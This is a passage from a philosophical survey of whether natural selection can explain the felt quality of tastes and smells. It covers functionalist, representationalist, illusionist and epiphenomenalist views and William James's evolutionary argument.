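Chalmers goes further in *The Conscious Mind*, arguing that if a world physically identical to ours could have lacked experience, or had inverted experiences, then the physical facts don't settle all the facts, and some form of dualism is true. Physicalists usually reply that imagining something doesn't make it possible. Before the chemistry was known, people could coherently suppose that water was not H₂O, but water could not have been anything else. Chalmers answers that those people were imagining a world that is possible,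 one where some other liquid fills the lakes and quenches thirst. In the same way, he thinks, people who imagine a zombie world are imagining a physical copy of ours where nothing feels like anything, and if that world is possible, dualism follows.

The evolutionary explanation of taste and smell faces a problem even if Chalmers is wrong about this. A physicalist can believe that the foulness of rot is a process in the brain and still admit that nobody understands why that process feels foul. Some physicalists reply that if the feeling is the process, there is no link between them to explain. Their reply would answer how the brain produces the feeling, but someone who accepted it could still wonder why the process feels foul rather than delightful.

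### Tsou's answer from evolution

Tsou (2013), in *Origins of the Qualitative Aspects of Consciousness*, thinks philosophers have confused the question of how experience arises from the brain with the question of why it arises. He agrees that how it arises is mysterious and thinks science can't explain it, but he thinks evolution can help explain why.

Tsou splits the second question in two again. If the question is why neural activity comes with experience at all, the answer lies in the history of our senses and nervous systems, and science does not have to find a deeper one. If the question is why particular neural states come with experience, biologists can answer case by case. Pain hurts because hurting taught animals to keep away from things like fire. Other feelings may be by-products. Tsou agrees with Elisabeth Lloyd that the female orgasm is one, and that it exists because the male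 orgasm is an adaptation and the two sexes develop from the same embryonic parts. On this approach, the pleasantness of sugar would be an adaptation, and the useless aftertaste of saccharin might be a by-product.

Tsou claims only that evolution explains why a neural state has some feeling instead of none. He accepts that a different feeling could have accompanied the same state, and says that asking why we have this one and not an equivalent one "sets the bar of explanation too high". So he doesn't try to explain why our feelings are not hedonically inverted.

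Tsou's example of pain needs more than this, though. He takes from William James the idea that harmful things feel bad because bad feelings help animals survive, which is an explanation of why burns hurt instead of delighting us. But if a delightful feeling would have done the same job, selection did not favour hurting in particular. So Tsou can't say both that a delightful feeling would have worked as well and that pain hurts because hurting was useful.

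Tsou's claim that evolution explains why there is a feeling instead of none also has a problem. Animals need a signal of damage to avoid fire, and selection explains why they have one. He says that a creature without felt pain would be at a disadvantage, but this is true only if an unfelt signal would have worked less well. Whether it would have is unsettled, and Pober raised the same question about pleasure as a common currency.

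Tsou's complaint that the bar is too high has some force, because scientists don't have to explain everything. But biologists often explain why a species has one of two equivalent traits. Hummingbirds, for example, taste sugar with a savoury receptor because their ancestors had lost the usual sweet one, and biologists know roughly how the receptor changed. To explain a feeling this way, they would need to know the animal's history and how its brain state produces that feeling. Tsou has set aside this "how" question as unanswerable. He can therefore separate "why" from "how" when explaining why signals exist, but not when explaining why they feel as they do, because that "why" depends on the "how".

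He may still be right that there is nothing more to find, though this is easier to accept for sensory identity than for valence. If no explanation exists for why the state that makes us eat is a pleasant one, then it is wrong to say that natural selection made sugar taste nice, because selection would explain only why we eat it.

### Harnad's complaint about recent theories

In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar criticism of a new collection of articles on the evolution of consciousness, which Fitch and colleagues had introduced. His blog post, *Pondering “consciousness”— but begging the question of sentience*, opens with a list of eight points by Harnad alone, and he lists ChatGPT as joint author of the rest.

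The list separates two problems. The first is how to tell which other creatures feel. Researchers can study this only indirectly, through what animals detect and how they react. The second is why animals feel what they detect, when they could simply detect it and react. According to the post, the contributors work on the first problem and take the second for granted. Feeling does play a part in learning and decisions, on the post's account, but none of them shows why the mechanisms they describe have to be felt.

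Harnad raises this objection against the proposal by Moncoucy and colleagues that experiences have value for those who have them. In Harnad's view, the proposal describes what pleasure does but assumes that the signal doing it is pleasant. The objection also applies to a chapter on animal memory, in which one contributor infers from rats' ability to remember what they found, where and when, that they relive the event. A rat could use the same record to find food without reliving anything.

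A reader can check for the assumption by replacing the word for the feeling with a neutral one. If the explanation works just as well, it didn't depend on the feeling. For example, "Pleasure makes a hungry animal choose sugar over water" still explains the animal's choice if "pleasure" is replaced with "a strong positive signal".

The complaint correctly identifies something these theories leave unexplained, but it doesn't show that they fail as biology. *Psychophysical Harmony* makes the same criticism of evolutionary explanations and adds that biologists may take the link between pain and avoidance as given, since explaining it isn't their job. The complaint also relies on step 2 of the argument, because it assumes that the same mechanism could have run without being felt. Someone who thinks that being pleased is just having a state that plays this role would say that replacing "pleasure"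 with "a strong positive signal" changes only the word. They would then have to show that any state playing the whole role must be felt.

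## Theories on which the feeling is part of the function

The argument that biology can't explain why rot smells foul assumes that an animal could do everything we do around rotten food and yet feel nothing, or enjoy the smell. Many philosophers reject this. They think a complete account of what a smell does, or of what it represents, would leave nothing about the feeling to explain. If they are right, natural selection shaped how sugar tastes when it shaped how animals respond to sugar.

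These theories disagree about what the feeling consists in, so some explain only valence, while others also explain sensory identity.

### Unpleasantness as a causal role

Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, makes it the kind of state it is. Anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap, whether it is made of wood or plastic. Similarly, a functionalist about valence thinks that a smell is unpleasant if it makes an animal turn away, avoid the place in future, weigh the smell against its hunger and, if the animal is a person, complain.

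This view fits well with an evolutionary explanation. Selection favours traits only for their effects, and on this view unpleasantness consists in its effects. Favouring animals that avoided rot was therefore the same as favouring animals that found it unpleasant. The view also rules out hedonic inversion, because a person who recoils from rotten eggs, dreads them and would pay to be rid of the smell meets every condition for finding it unpleasant.

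Functionalists can also answer the case of Amy's twin, whose day at the amusement park feels exactly like Amy's although she is disposed to end it. On their theory, the twin's day is miserable only if she also remembers it with a shudder, warns her friends off the park and refuses to go back. It is harder to believe that a twin who differs from Amy in all these ways feels just as Amy does.

The main difficulty is that functionalism seems to get the order of explanation wrong. *Painful reasons*, which defends a rival theory, argues that pain has the effects it does because it hurts, not the other way round. Likewise, we ordinarily think that a person takes a second bite of banana because the first was pleasant. If being pleasant is just tending to cause second bites, that explanation is like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep.

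David Armstrong and David Lewis avoided this problem by identifying pain with whatever state fills the role, instead of with the role itself. Just as "the mayor" refers to a particular person by their office, "the unpleasantness of the smell" would refer to a particular brain process by its role, and that process causes people to step back. But on this view, the process can occur without playing its usual role. Lewis accepted that a madman could be in pain without any of the usual reactions, because his brain is in the state that plays the role of pain in other people. Someone could then ask why this process feels foul, which is the question that functionalists hoped to avoid.

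Functionalists can extend the theory to explain what makes a taste sweet rather than salty by including more in its functional role. Sweetness resembles some tastes more than others, people and mice can tell it from salt, and it stays attractive over a wide range of strengths. Salt is attractive when weak, repellent when strong, and much more attractive to an animal short of sodium. Anyone who imagines sugar tasting the way salt does, with behaviour unchanged, has to imagine a salty quality with all the functional properties of sweetness. The more of these properties we include, the less obvious it is that the quality is still saltiness. But this only makes the swap harder to imagine, and a determined opponent can still imagine it.

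### Dennett and the sweetness of honey

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a short evolutionary version of functionalism in a 2009 talk. He argued that honey seems sweet to us because we evolved to like it, and that we have this backwards when we suppose we like honey because it is sweet. On his account, there is no sweetness to be found in glucose molecules, so explaining why glucose is sweet means studying the brains of animals that benefit from eating it. Dennett called this reversal a "strange inversion of reasoning", a phrase that a Victorian critic had used against Darwin.

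The claim that sweetness is not in the sugar molecule is well supported. The same syrup tastes sweet to a child but not to a cat, and hummingbirds regained an attraction to sugar that their ancestors had lost. But everyone in the dispute can accept this. Chalmers, for example, could agree and still ask why the child's brain state feels as it does.

Dennett's more important claim is that sweetness came into existence with the wiring that makes animals seek sugar. The idea of inverted laws assumes that pleasant and foul feelings exist independently of such wiring, so that a law of nature could attach either one to the state that makes animals eat. Dennett rejects this assumption, so on his view there was never a stage at which a different feeling could have evolved for the same function.

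If this is right, it explains valence but not yet sensory identity, because liking a taste doesn't make it sweet. Mice like both weak salt and sweetener but can tell them apart, and a person who has had too much dessert still recognises sugar. Dennett would add other reactions, such as recognising, comparing and craving, and say that sweetness is nothing more than all these reactions together. This is the functionalist account again, with the same difficulty. Dennett's inversion describes how things would be if no feelings existed apart from reactions, but it gives someone who thinks such feelings exist little reason to change their mind.

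### Tastes as representations of food

The philosophers Fred Dretske, William Lycan and Michael Tye think that experiences represent things, much as a belief can be about Paris or a fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank, and that this gives experiences their character. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, split the theory into three claims. The first is that how an experience feels is a matter of what it represents and the manner in which it does so. The second is that this manner is physical or functional, such as being available to influence beliefs. The third is that representing is a kind of tracking, much as a thermometer tracks temperature.

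Tye defines tracking more precisely. On his account, a state represents that something is so if, in optimal conditions, the state would occur when and only when that thing is so, and because it is so. Optimal conditions are, roughly, those in which the sense evolved to work.

Brian Cutter and Tye applied this to pain in 2011. According to their formula, quoted in Martinez's *Tye's new take on pain*, a pain represents a certain type of disturbance at a certain place in the body, and represents it as bad for the individual to some degree. On their account, something is bad for the individual if it hinders the body or one of its systems from performing its function. Representing the disturbance makes a pain stabbing or dull, and representing it as bad makes it hurt. Applied to food, the theory is that a banana tastes sweet because the experience represents a chemical property of the fruit, and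 pleasant because it represents the fruit as good for the eater.

The theory aims to explain both valence and sensory identity. It also explains some facts about taste. Sugar is better for a fasting person than for someone who has just drunk a large dose of glucose, so it should taste less pleasant after the glucose, as it did in Cabanac's experiments. On this theory, sucralose tastes pleasant because the sense of taste misrepresents it, like a fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is empty.

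Tye supports the theory by observing that when we attend to an experience, such as the sweetness of a banana, we seem to find a quality of the banana, not of our own minds. Bourget and Mendelovici find another argument more promising. Any theory of consciousness has to predict which experience goes with which physical state, and they think nobody has come close to doing this without linking experiences to what brain states track. They doubt that the theory succeeds, but find it hard even to formulate an alternative.

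The philosopher Adam Pautz, an opponent of the theory, points out another of its strengths in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*. A dualist needs many laws connecting brain states with experiences, and each law needs an explanation. An identity needs no explanation; nobody has to explain, for example, why water always accompanies H₂O.

### A taste with a history

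On Dretske's theory, natural selection is part of what a taste is. A brain state represents sugar because its evolved function is to indicate sugar, so the taste depends on the animal's ancestry as well as its present condition.

If lightning struck a swamp and by chance created an exact physical copy of a living person, the copy would have no ancestors, so its brain states would have no evolutionary functions. On Dretske's theory, those states would therefore represent nothing, and the copy would taste nothing when it ate a banana, even though it would smile and ask for another. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks that a copy of himself with no evolutionary history would be as conscious as he is.

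Dretske admitted that his opponents' intuition about such cases is powerful, but didn't think it decisive. An exact copy of a fuel gauge, formed by chance and connected to nothing, isn't a fuel gauge. Pautz goes further and thinks the intuition can't settle whether experience depends on history. Such cases may well be too far-fetched to refute the theory, but they show how much someone who holds it has to accept.

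Bourget and Mendelovici raise a problem that matters more for evolutionary explanations. Suppose someone sees a tomato in the fridge and reaches for it. The immediate cause of the reach must be something in the person's body at that moment. If the way the tomato looks consists partly in facts about the person's ancestors, the look can't be that cause. On such a view, the foulness of a rotten egg couldn't directly make anyone step back either.

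Dretske accepted this and gave experiences a different explanatory role. A state's function of indicating sugar helps to explain why animals go into that state when sugar is present. But this reverses the usual evolutionary story, in which pleasantness is a trait that spread because it made animals eat. On Dretske's account, it would be a status that a brain state acquired because selection had favoured that state for detecting good food.

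A more general difficulty is that what a taste tracks often looks quite unlike the taste. Quinine, caffeine and magnesium sulphate share no obvious chemical property that could be bitterness. Bourget and Mendelovici think Tye's account of pain faces a dilemma. Nerves can track bodily damage, but damage doesn't seem to capture how pain feels. Badness captures part of how pain feels, but it isn't clear that a nervous system can track badness.

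### One berry and two species

Pautz, in *A Simple View of Consciousness*, argues from measurements. How sweet something tastes has a complicated, non-linear relation to its chemistry, but rises in proportion to the response of the nerves. Tastes that seem alike produce similar patterns of activity across nerve fibres. Likewise, a bodily disturbance much less than twice as great can hurt twice as much, and when the pain doubles, so does the firing of neurons in the brain. How an experience feels therefore seems to correspond more closely to activity in the brain than to the thing being sensed.

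Pautz then imagines creatures that track the same thing with different brains. In his case about taste, Yuck and Yum belong to groups that evolved separately, and their taste systems respond to the same chemical in the same food. The food poisons Yuck's kind and nourishes Yum's, so Yuck evolved to recoil from it and Yum to seek it out. If a taste's character depended only on the chemical it tracks, the food would taste the same to both. Pautz thinks it much more reasonable to suppose that it tastes different to them, given how differently their brains and bodies react.

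Cutter and Tye replied to his parallel case about pain, in which the same kind of injury is slightly harmful to one creature and very harmful to another. They argued that the two pains represent the same injury but different degrees of badness, because badness is always badness *for* someone. The reply extends easily to food. Yuck's experience is unpleasant because it represents the food as bad for Yuck, and Yum's is pleasant because it represents the food as good for Yum.

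That explains a difference in valence but not in sensory quality. If the food tastes bitter to Yuck and sweet to Yum, representing it as bad or good doesn't explain the difference, since many things that are bad for an animal don't taste bitter. Defenders of the theory could reply that both creatures taste the same quality and only Yum likes it. Pautz's evidence counts against this reply, because the creatures' brains would differ in the ways that go with different taste qualities in humans.

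In the comments under Martinez's post, Pautz also disputes what the reply says about badness. He imagines a fruit that always contains a chemical, C, and usually contains a poison too. A species evolves to recoil from C. When an animal of that species eats a fruit with C but no poison, it still recoils. C causes the recoil, whether or not the fruit is harmful. On Tye's definition, a state represents only what causes it in optimal conditions, so the animal's experience represents C and not badness.

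To avoid this problem, Martinez suggested counting conditions as optimal only when the fruit really is poisonous. Pautz answered that this doesn't help, because whether the poison caused the reaction depends on what would have happened without it, and the animal would still have recoiled. He compared the animal to a detector that beeps at things because they are red, in a place where all red things happen to be radioactive.

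Martinez agreed. He noted that an earlier version of Tye's definition, which required only that the state correlate with what it represents, avoids the objection, but he thought such definitions too simple to settle what a state represents. Pautz's fruit example also shows a limit of the evolutionary account. The danger of the fruit explains why the species has a taste system that rejects C, but it doesn't explain any particular rejection, as it would have to on a theory that unpleasantness represents danger.

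Pautz concludes that nobody can analyse awareness of a quality in terms of tracking or any other physical relation. The neural evidence alone doesn't establish this, since someone who identifies tastes with brain states could accept all of it.

### Evaluations and commands

Even if a bad taste is a signal about food, philosophers disagree about what sort of signal it is. Peter Carruthers thinks valence is an evaluation, in which the brain represents how good or bad something is by degrees, as it represents how loud a sound is. Other systems then use this representation to choose and learn. Other philosophers compare valence to a command. Colin Klein thinks the pain of a twisted ankle is an order not to move it. Jonathan Birch, Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward think the command is about the experience itself and amounts to "more of this" or "less of this".

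The argument for treating unpleasantness as a command is that it moves us directly. A person can judge that a cake is bad for them without any inclination to stop eating, but nobody finds a mouthful revolting without some urge to spit it out. An evaluation seems to need something more to motivate action.

Carruthers argues that a command is not enough either. To be useful for decisions and learning, its strength would have to match how good or bad things really are for the animal. He concludes that the theory needs an evaluation as well, and that it would be simpler without the command. He adds that in the human brain the tendency to act seems to arise independently of valence, which suggests that the two have a common cause. Mikhalevich, who reports both sides, is not persuaded by the appeal to simplicity, because the simplest account of a mind need not be the true one.

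How well commands can serve as a common currency depends on how finely they are graded. Klein suggests that a hungry and thirsty animal needs to know only which problem to deal with first, not that it is twice as hungry as it is thirsty. A ranking would be enough for this, but Cabanac's volunteers appeared to add the pleasure of a game to the discomfort of the cold, and rankings can't be added. Klein allows that commands could have numerical strengths, in which case they could serve as a common currency as well as evaluations can.

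The accounts differ on whether valence has to be conscious.

| Account | What the foulness of a rotten egg would be | Must it be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A representation that the egg is bad for the animal, to some degree | No |
| Command about the body or its surroundings | An order to get away from the egg | Not because it is a command |
| Command about the experience | An order to have less of this very experience | Yes |

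Carruthers points out that a representation of value need not be conscious, but he thinks command theories do imply that valence is always conscious. That follows if the command is about an experience, because the experience must then exist. It is less clear for commands like Klein's, since the brain constantly sends the gut and pupils commands that nobody feels.

Theorists who define valence as conscious have to be careful about what they count as valence. Mikhalevich notes that, on this definition, bacteria would be conscious if approaching and avoiding things were enough for valence.

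The command about experience also fits natural selection imperfectly. Survival depends on keeping rotten meat out of the stomach, but someone could obey the command by pinching their nose and still eat the meat. This may not have mattered much if our ancestors usually ended the smell by leaving the meat alone. A similar mismatch explains why people drink diet cola, which gives them more of the sweet taste without the sugar.

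Neither evaluations nor commands explain what makes a smell the particular smell it is. Sour milk and rotten eggs could be equally bad, or both come with the command "less of this", and still smell different.

### Humphrey's wriggling animal

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey directly addresses sensory identity. In *The Privatization of Sensation* (2000), he starts by asking why we have sensations at all, when survival usually depends on what is out there rather than on what is happening at our own tongue or eye. He answers that perception relies on memory and guesswork, and that sensations keep it from losing touch with the present by marking what is happening now.

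Humphrey admits that this doesn't explain why sensations have the qualities they do, since any quality could mark the present. He also grants that these qualities are now private. If someone's sensations of salt and sugar were swapped, nobody else could tell, so selection couldn't act on the difference. He proposes that the qualities were once public and that selection shaped them then.

His account begins with a simple animal like an amoeba, which wriggles one way when salt touches its surface and another way when sugar does. Selection favours the wriggle that deals best with each substance, but the animal feels nothing yet. Later, the animal benefits from keeping track of what is affecting it. The commands that produce its wriggles already carry this information, including where the substance is, what kind it is and what to do about it, so the animal can monitor its own commands. On this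 view, sensing salt is monitoring the command to wriggle "saltily".

Later still, the wriggles stop being useful, but the animal can't stop issuing the commands because it now relies on them to know what is happening to it. The commands travel less and less far towards the body's surface, until they run in a loop inside the brain. Selection no longer acts on their form at that point, but the form survives, much as clock hands still turn the way a sundial's shadow moves in the northern hemisphere, although the other direction would work just as well.

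This would explain how a quality could be private and useless today and still be a product of selection. It is also one of the few accounts that explain valence and sensory identity in the same way, since the wriggle differs between acceptance and rejection, and from one substance to another.

Humphrey calls his story a cartoon and offers no direct evidence that it happened. It fits the behavior of newborn babies fairly well, because they make different faces for sweet, sour and bitter drops. These faces also suggest that reactions to taste never became wholly private. Smell is harder to fit in, because people can distinguish a great many smells and our ancestors are unlikely to have had a separate movement for each.

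The larger difficulty is explaining why monitoring the command for the salty wriggle feels salty instead of sweet, or feels like anything, even if selection fixed the wriggle's exact form and our brains still issue the command. Humphrey's answer assumes that the quality of the feeling is nothing more than the style of the response, which is close to what functionalists believe. His history explains why we have these qualities and not others if that assumption is right, but otherwise it explains only why the responses take the form they do.

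### Denying that there is anything left over

Illusionists such as Frankish (2025), in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, explicitly deny that there are any qualia, if that word means private properties of experience that no account of what experiences do can capture. Some of the other theories only imply this. Frankish accepts that people taste sugar and are in pain, but he thinks that a taste is a complicated set of sensitivities and reactions, including reactions to one's own state, and that introspection gives us a distorted picture of it. The theory applies to sensory identity as much as to valence.

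Frankish's best argument is that a feeling can have an evolutionary explanation only if it is part of the function. Selection can favour a feeling only if the feeling makes a difference to behaviour. Experiments can detect anything that makes such a difference, and scientists can describe it by its effects. If some part of the feeling can't be described this way, selection can't favour it. A Darwinian account of why rot smells foul therefore requires giving up the idea that the foulness is irreducibly private.

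The argument shows what an evolutionary explanation requires, but not that one exists. An epiphenomenalist could accept every step and conclude that foulness has no evolutionary explanation. Illusionists also have to explain what in the brain makes people believe so firmly that a rotten egg has a private foul quality if it doesn't. Many philosophers doubt that seeming and being can be distinguished here, because a smell that seems revolting to someone is revolting to them.

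Frankish's criticism of Veit shows how hard it is to hold that a feeling is both useful and private. He agrees with Veit that consciousness began with evaluation, but he objects when Veit writes of "a commanding sensation" and a common currency that animals really feel. Dennett had mocked the idea of an inner theatre where experiences appear before an audience of one, and Frankish accuses Veit of keeping a small version of it, an inner currency exchange where value is presented, felt and then acted on. He thinks this leaves the gap between brain and experience as wide as before, however simple the feeling. He adds that a brain state needs no inner feel to guide choices, because any state with the right effects will do and selection is sensitive only to effects.

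Veit thinks that the feeling is the state that coordinates the animal's behaviour, but he keeps the word "qualia". He argues that physicists kept the word "energy" while their idea of it changed, and that biologists still talk about lions although they no longer think species have fixed essences. Frankish thinks the comparison fails because people can't point to each other's qualia the way they can point to the same animal, and because philosophers introduced the term for what functional descriptions were supposed to leave out.

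The effect of Veit's answer on his own theory matters more than the argument over words. In a passage of his book that Frankish quotes, Veit had said that feelings are as they are because otherwise they could not do their job. If the feeling and the function are identical, this explains no more than saying that a wing has to be a wing in order to fly. Veit has good reason to drop the inner currency exchange, but he also loses the suggestion that how a state feels explains why it works.

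Veit and Frankish also disagree about whether function is all that matters. Veit prefers a mixture of functionalism and the view that feelings are identical with particular material states, and he thinks it is too early to choose between them. Frankish asks which aspect of consciousness could depend on the material rather than on what the material does. This question is awkward for Veit because, if the material matters, something with the same control system built from other parts might feel nothing, and selection for the control system would not have been enough to make rot smell foul.

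## William James's argument and the match between feeling and fitness

Things that helped our ancestors survive mostly feel pleasant, and things that harmed them mostly feel unpleasant. This match between feeling and fitness is striking unless, as functionalists and illusionists hold, a feeling is nothing more than what it does. In that case, it is no mystery that the state that makes people eat sugar is pleasant. The match would be a strange coincidence if pleasure and displeasure had no effects, as epiphenomenalism claims. In 1890 the American psychologist and philosopher William James used it to argue against epiphenomenalism, and philosophers still dispute his argument.

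### An animal that enjoyed suffocating

James was answering Thomas Huxley, who had argued in an 1874 lecture that people and animals are conscious automata. In an 1879 essay, James complained that this made consciousness a passenger that may stay on board but may not touch the helm. He made the argument more fully in *The Principles of Psychology*. The argument may be older. Writers often credit it to a book Herbert Spencer published in 1870, according to Besedin's *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?* (2016).

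James observed that hunger, suffocation, burns, wounds and poisoning feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. Spencer had explained this pattern by natural selection, and James pointed out that the explanation works only if feelings have effects. He wrote that an animal that enjoyed suffocating would live for four or five minutes if its enjoyment made it put its head under water. But if the enjoyment had no effect on behaviour, the animal could come up for air as often as any other, and selection could not remove the odd pleasure. For all we could tell, burning might then be delightful and breathing agony.

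His argument has four steps.

1. Things that benefit the body mostly feel pleasant, and things that harm it mostly feel unpleasant.
2. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this, because animals that enjoyed harmful things would seek them out and die.
3. If feelings don't affect behaviour, selection can't explain it, and there is no other good explanation.
4. So feelings probably do affect behaviour.

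James was inferring the best explanation, not offering a proof, so his conclusion is only probable. Robinson is an epiphenomenalist, but his *James's Evolutionary Argument* (2014) defends the way James put the argument. It states James's conclusion as the claim that the hypothesis that pleasures and pains have effects is better than the hypothesis that they don't. Karl Popper later tried to prove that consciousness is useful, arguing that it evolved and that useless things don't evolve. His argument fails because useless things do evolve, as men's nipples did. James's version avoids this problem because it depends on which feelings go with which events.

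The match has exceptions. James mentioned drunkenness, which people enjoy although it harms them, and replied that the exceptions involve experiences that are either not vital or not universal. Other exceptions reflect a change in how we live. Gaudry (2018), in *Liking What's Good for You*, gives the example of salt. Hunter-gatherers lost salt by sweating and could run short of it, so a taste for salt helped them, but the same taste now contributes to high blood pressure.

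The argument concerns valence, meaning how good or bad a sensation feels, and not which sensation it is. If sugar tasted like salt but was as enjoyable as it is now, feeling would still match fitness. Zietsch thinks the structure of our sensations looks adaptive too. Anyone can put musical notes in order from low to high by how they sound, but few people could put colours in order of wavelength by how they look. Large animals tend to make low sounds, so a listener can learn something about danger from pitch, whereas the wavelength of light doesn't rise or fall with anything that mattered to our ancestors. This is less puzzling than the match in valence, because the way the brain processes sound and light may explain which sensations we can put in order, as Chalmers would accept.

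### Klein's case that the match is an adaptation

Klein (2019) argues in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* that James knew about by-products and had ways of recognising them, so the usual answer to him, that feelings are a by-product of useful brain processes, underrates his argument. *The Principles of Psychology* treats the paralysing fear of heights as a by-product, like seasickness, because people differ enormously in how strongly they feel it and its harms are more obvious than its uses. An animal built for climbing would do better to stay calm. The basic pleasures and pains show neither sign of being by-products. Almost everyone finds suffocation horrible, for example, and the horror seems well suited to keeping people alive.

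Klein connects these tests with complexity and precision, two features that biologists still treat as signs of adaptation. Birds have an intricate structure full of blood vessels, called the pecten, in front of the retina. Biologists suspected that it was an adaptation before they had a good idea of what it was for, because chance rarely produces anything so complicated. The Australian triggerplant is an example of precision. When an insect lands on the flower, a column swings up and dabs it with pollen, which works only if the column and petals have the right size, shape and weight.

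Klein argues that feelings are similar across people and match what the body needs or should avoid. In 1877 the writer Grant Allen catalogued pains ranging from chapped lips to gallstones, and people nearly everywhere would rank many of them in the same order. Breaking a leg hurts more than pulling out a hair, for instance, and worse injuries generally hurt more. The kind of feeling also suits the need, since a dehydrated person wants water and a person short of sodium craves salt. Klein concludes that selection must have shaped this pattern, which it could not have done if feelings had no effects.

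The argument applies to inborn and universal reactions, so it is stronger for sweet and bitter tastes than for the smell of rot, which people may have to learn to dislike.

Even where a reaction is inborn, its complexity and precision may come from the brain and not from the feeling. James compared feelings, as Huxley saw them, to a traveller's shadow. The shadow copies the complicated movements of the traveller's legs precisely, but natural selection shaped only the legs, and the laws of light make the shadow match them. An epiphenomenalist can likewise say that selection shaped a brain that ranks injuries precisely, and that feelings match the ranking because laws of nature connect them to it.

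Philosophers have had a similar exchange about the unity of consciousness. Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham argued in 2000 that consciousness is probably an adaptation because it combines information from several senses in a complicated way. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, 2015) replied that an unconscious process might do the combining, with unified experience as its by-product. Klein thinks this reply doesn't work against James, because someone might claim that a single moment of experience has no parts and that all the complexity belongs to the brain, but nobody can claim this about pains that occur years apart. That is true, but a shadow's movements are also complicated and spread over time, so the epiphenomenalist can accept that the pattern of feelings is complex and still trace it to the brain.

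The comparison with shadows is incomplete, because physicists can explain a shadow's shape but nobody knows why the laws connecting brains and feelings pair worse injuries with worse feelings.

### The polar bear's heavy coat

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) replied to evolutionary arguments by suggesting that feelings are by-products of brain processes that helped animals survive. He compared them to the weight of a polar bear's coat. The weight slows the bear down, but this is consistent with natural selection. Selection favoured thick coats because they are warm, and the weight came with the warmth.

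Jackson also answered people who find it obvious that pain makes them pull away. He argued that one brain process could cause both the pain and the movement. He compared this to a Western in which the image of a fist moves across the screen and then the image of another man's head jerks back. The film and the projector cause both images, although the first seems to cause the second.

Zack Robinson, Maley and Piccinini develop a broader view in which consciousness may be either a by-product or an accident that spread by chance, as they think eye colour did. Their view differs from epiphenomenalism because a by-product can have effects. For example, the cortex's pinkish-grey colour affects how it reflects light, but selection did not favour brains for their colour.

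They also say a harmful by-product should last only if it can't be separated from a trait whose benefit outweighs the harm. Suppose a species has useful horns that are bright white, which makes the animals easier for predators to see. If the animals could grow duller horns, selection would eventually remove the white. If the horns could only be white, the colour would last as long as the benefit of horns outweighed the risk. They think consciousness is a good candidate for a by-product because nobody has established what it is for, and it might simply accompany a brain of a certain complexity.

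This may explain why feelings exist, but James was asking why each feeling accompanies what it does. Anyone who knows that a polar bear's thicker coat contains more fur can work out that it will weigh more. But nothing known about the brain state that makes a person eat sugar lets anyone work out that it will feel pleasant. If useful brain states merely produce some feeling or other, they could as easily have made sugar taste revolting and rot smell delightful.

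William Robinson, the epiphenomenalist who defends James's way of putting the argument, tries to fill this gap. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the brain's sensory systems from its reward system. When someone eats a banana, events in the sensory systems produce the sweet taste, and events in the reward system make the person keep eating. He proposes that "pleasure" refers to whatever such reward events produce in consciousness. Sensory systems help an animal tell things apart and plan, and a reward system helps it decide quickly, so selection favoured brains in which the two worked together. Useful food therefore sets off reward events, which produce pleasure, although the pleasure itself has no effects.

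Zietsch objects that Robinson's proposal makes the match true by definition. On that proposal, if reward events had produced the feeling we now call revulsion, we would have called that feeling "pleasure" and said that sugar was a pleasure to eat. We can still ask why reward events produce the feeling they do. But the proposal makes the puzzle smaller, since it needs only one link between reward events and a feeling, not a separate link for every food, injury and comfort.

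### Why feelings with effects don't explain the match

James thought the match was easy to explain if feelings have effects. But Corabi (2014), in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, and Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, argue that physicalism and interactionism, as most philosophers understand them, explain the match no better than epiphenomenalism does.

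Interactionism holds that feelings are not physical but affect the body. On this view, mutations can change which feeling a food produces, and selection can act on these differences. Selection can't change what a feeling does, because a psychophysical law determines that. If the law is that pleasure makes animals approach things, selection will favour animals that enjoy sugar, as James said. If the law were inverted, so that displeasure made animals approach things, selection would favour animals that hated the taste of sugar and ate it eagerly.

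According to interactionism, there are laws connecting feelings to behaviour, but the theory doesn't specify which laws. According to physicalism, pleasure is some physical state, but that theory similarly leaves open which one. Before anyone investigates, the state that makes animals eat could turn out to be pleasure, displeasure or neither.

Robinson points out that identifying pleasure with a brain state would not be enough to explain why pleasure matches fitness. Suppose pleasure is a particular pattern of firing in certain neurons. What that pattern makes an animal do depends on which other neurons those neurons connect to, so a brain could have evolved in which the same pattern caused retreat. In such a brain, selection would have led burns and poisons to trigger the pattern, and the animal would have felt pleasure as it retreated from them.

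Each view can predict the match if it adds a specific claim.

| View | General claim | What it must add to predict the match |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | The brain causes feelings, which have no physical effects | The brain states that cause approach also cause pleasure |
| Interactionism | Feelings are not physical but affect behaviour | Pleasure causes approach |
| Physicalism | Feelings are physical | Pleasure is a physical state that causes approach |

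Each view must make a similar addition for displeasure and avoidance. All three predict that sugar will taste good and poison bad, but only with the additions.

A rule from probability theory shows what this means for James. Evidence changes the odds between two theories according to how strongly each theory led us to expect it:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the match if feelings have effects) / (probability of the match if they have none)

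James needed the fraction to be well above 1. If Corabi and Mørch are right, neither hypothesis predicts which feeling goes with approach, so the match is equally likely under both. The fraction is then 1, and the match does not support either hypothesis over the other.

Mørch adds that none of the specific claims is a good explanation, because each is about as specific as the facts it is meant to explain and raises the further question of why that law or identity holds. The first objection seems overstated, since a single law tying pleasure to approach would cover fruit, warmth, rest and much else. But epiphenomenalists can also propose a single law, so this doesn't help James.

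Robinson accepts the point about laws but disagrees with Corabi about what the evidence is. Corabi replaces the general match with highly specific facts, such as that a certain kind of cut produces a certain movement and a certain feeling. Robinson objects that these facts leave out that the cut is harmful and that the feeling is unpleasant, which is what James wanted to explain. He adds that selection wouldn't predict such exact facts. Once rotten meat smells bad enough for people to leave it alone, a slightly worse smell gives little advantage.

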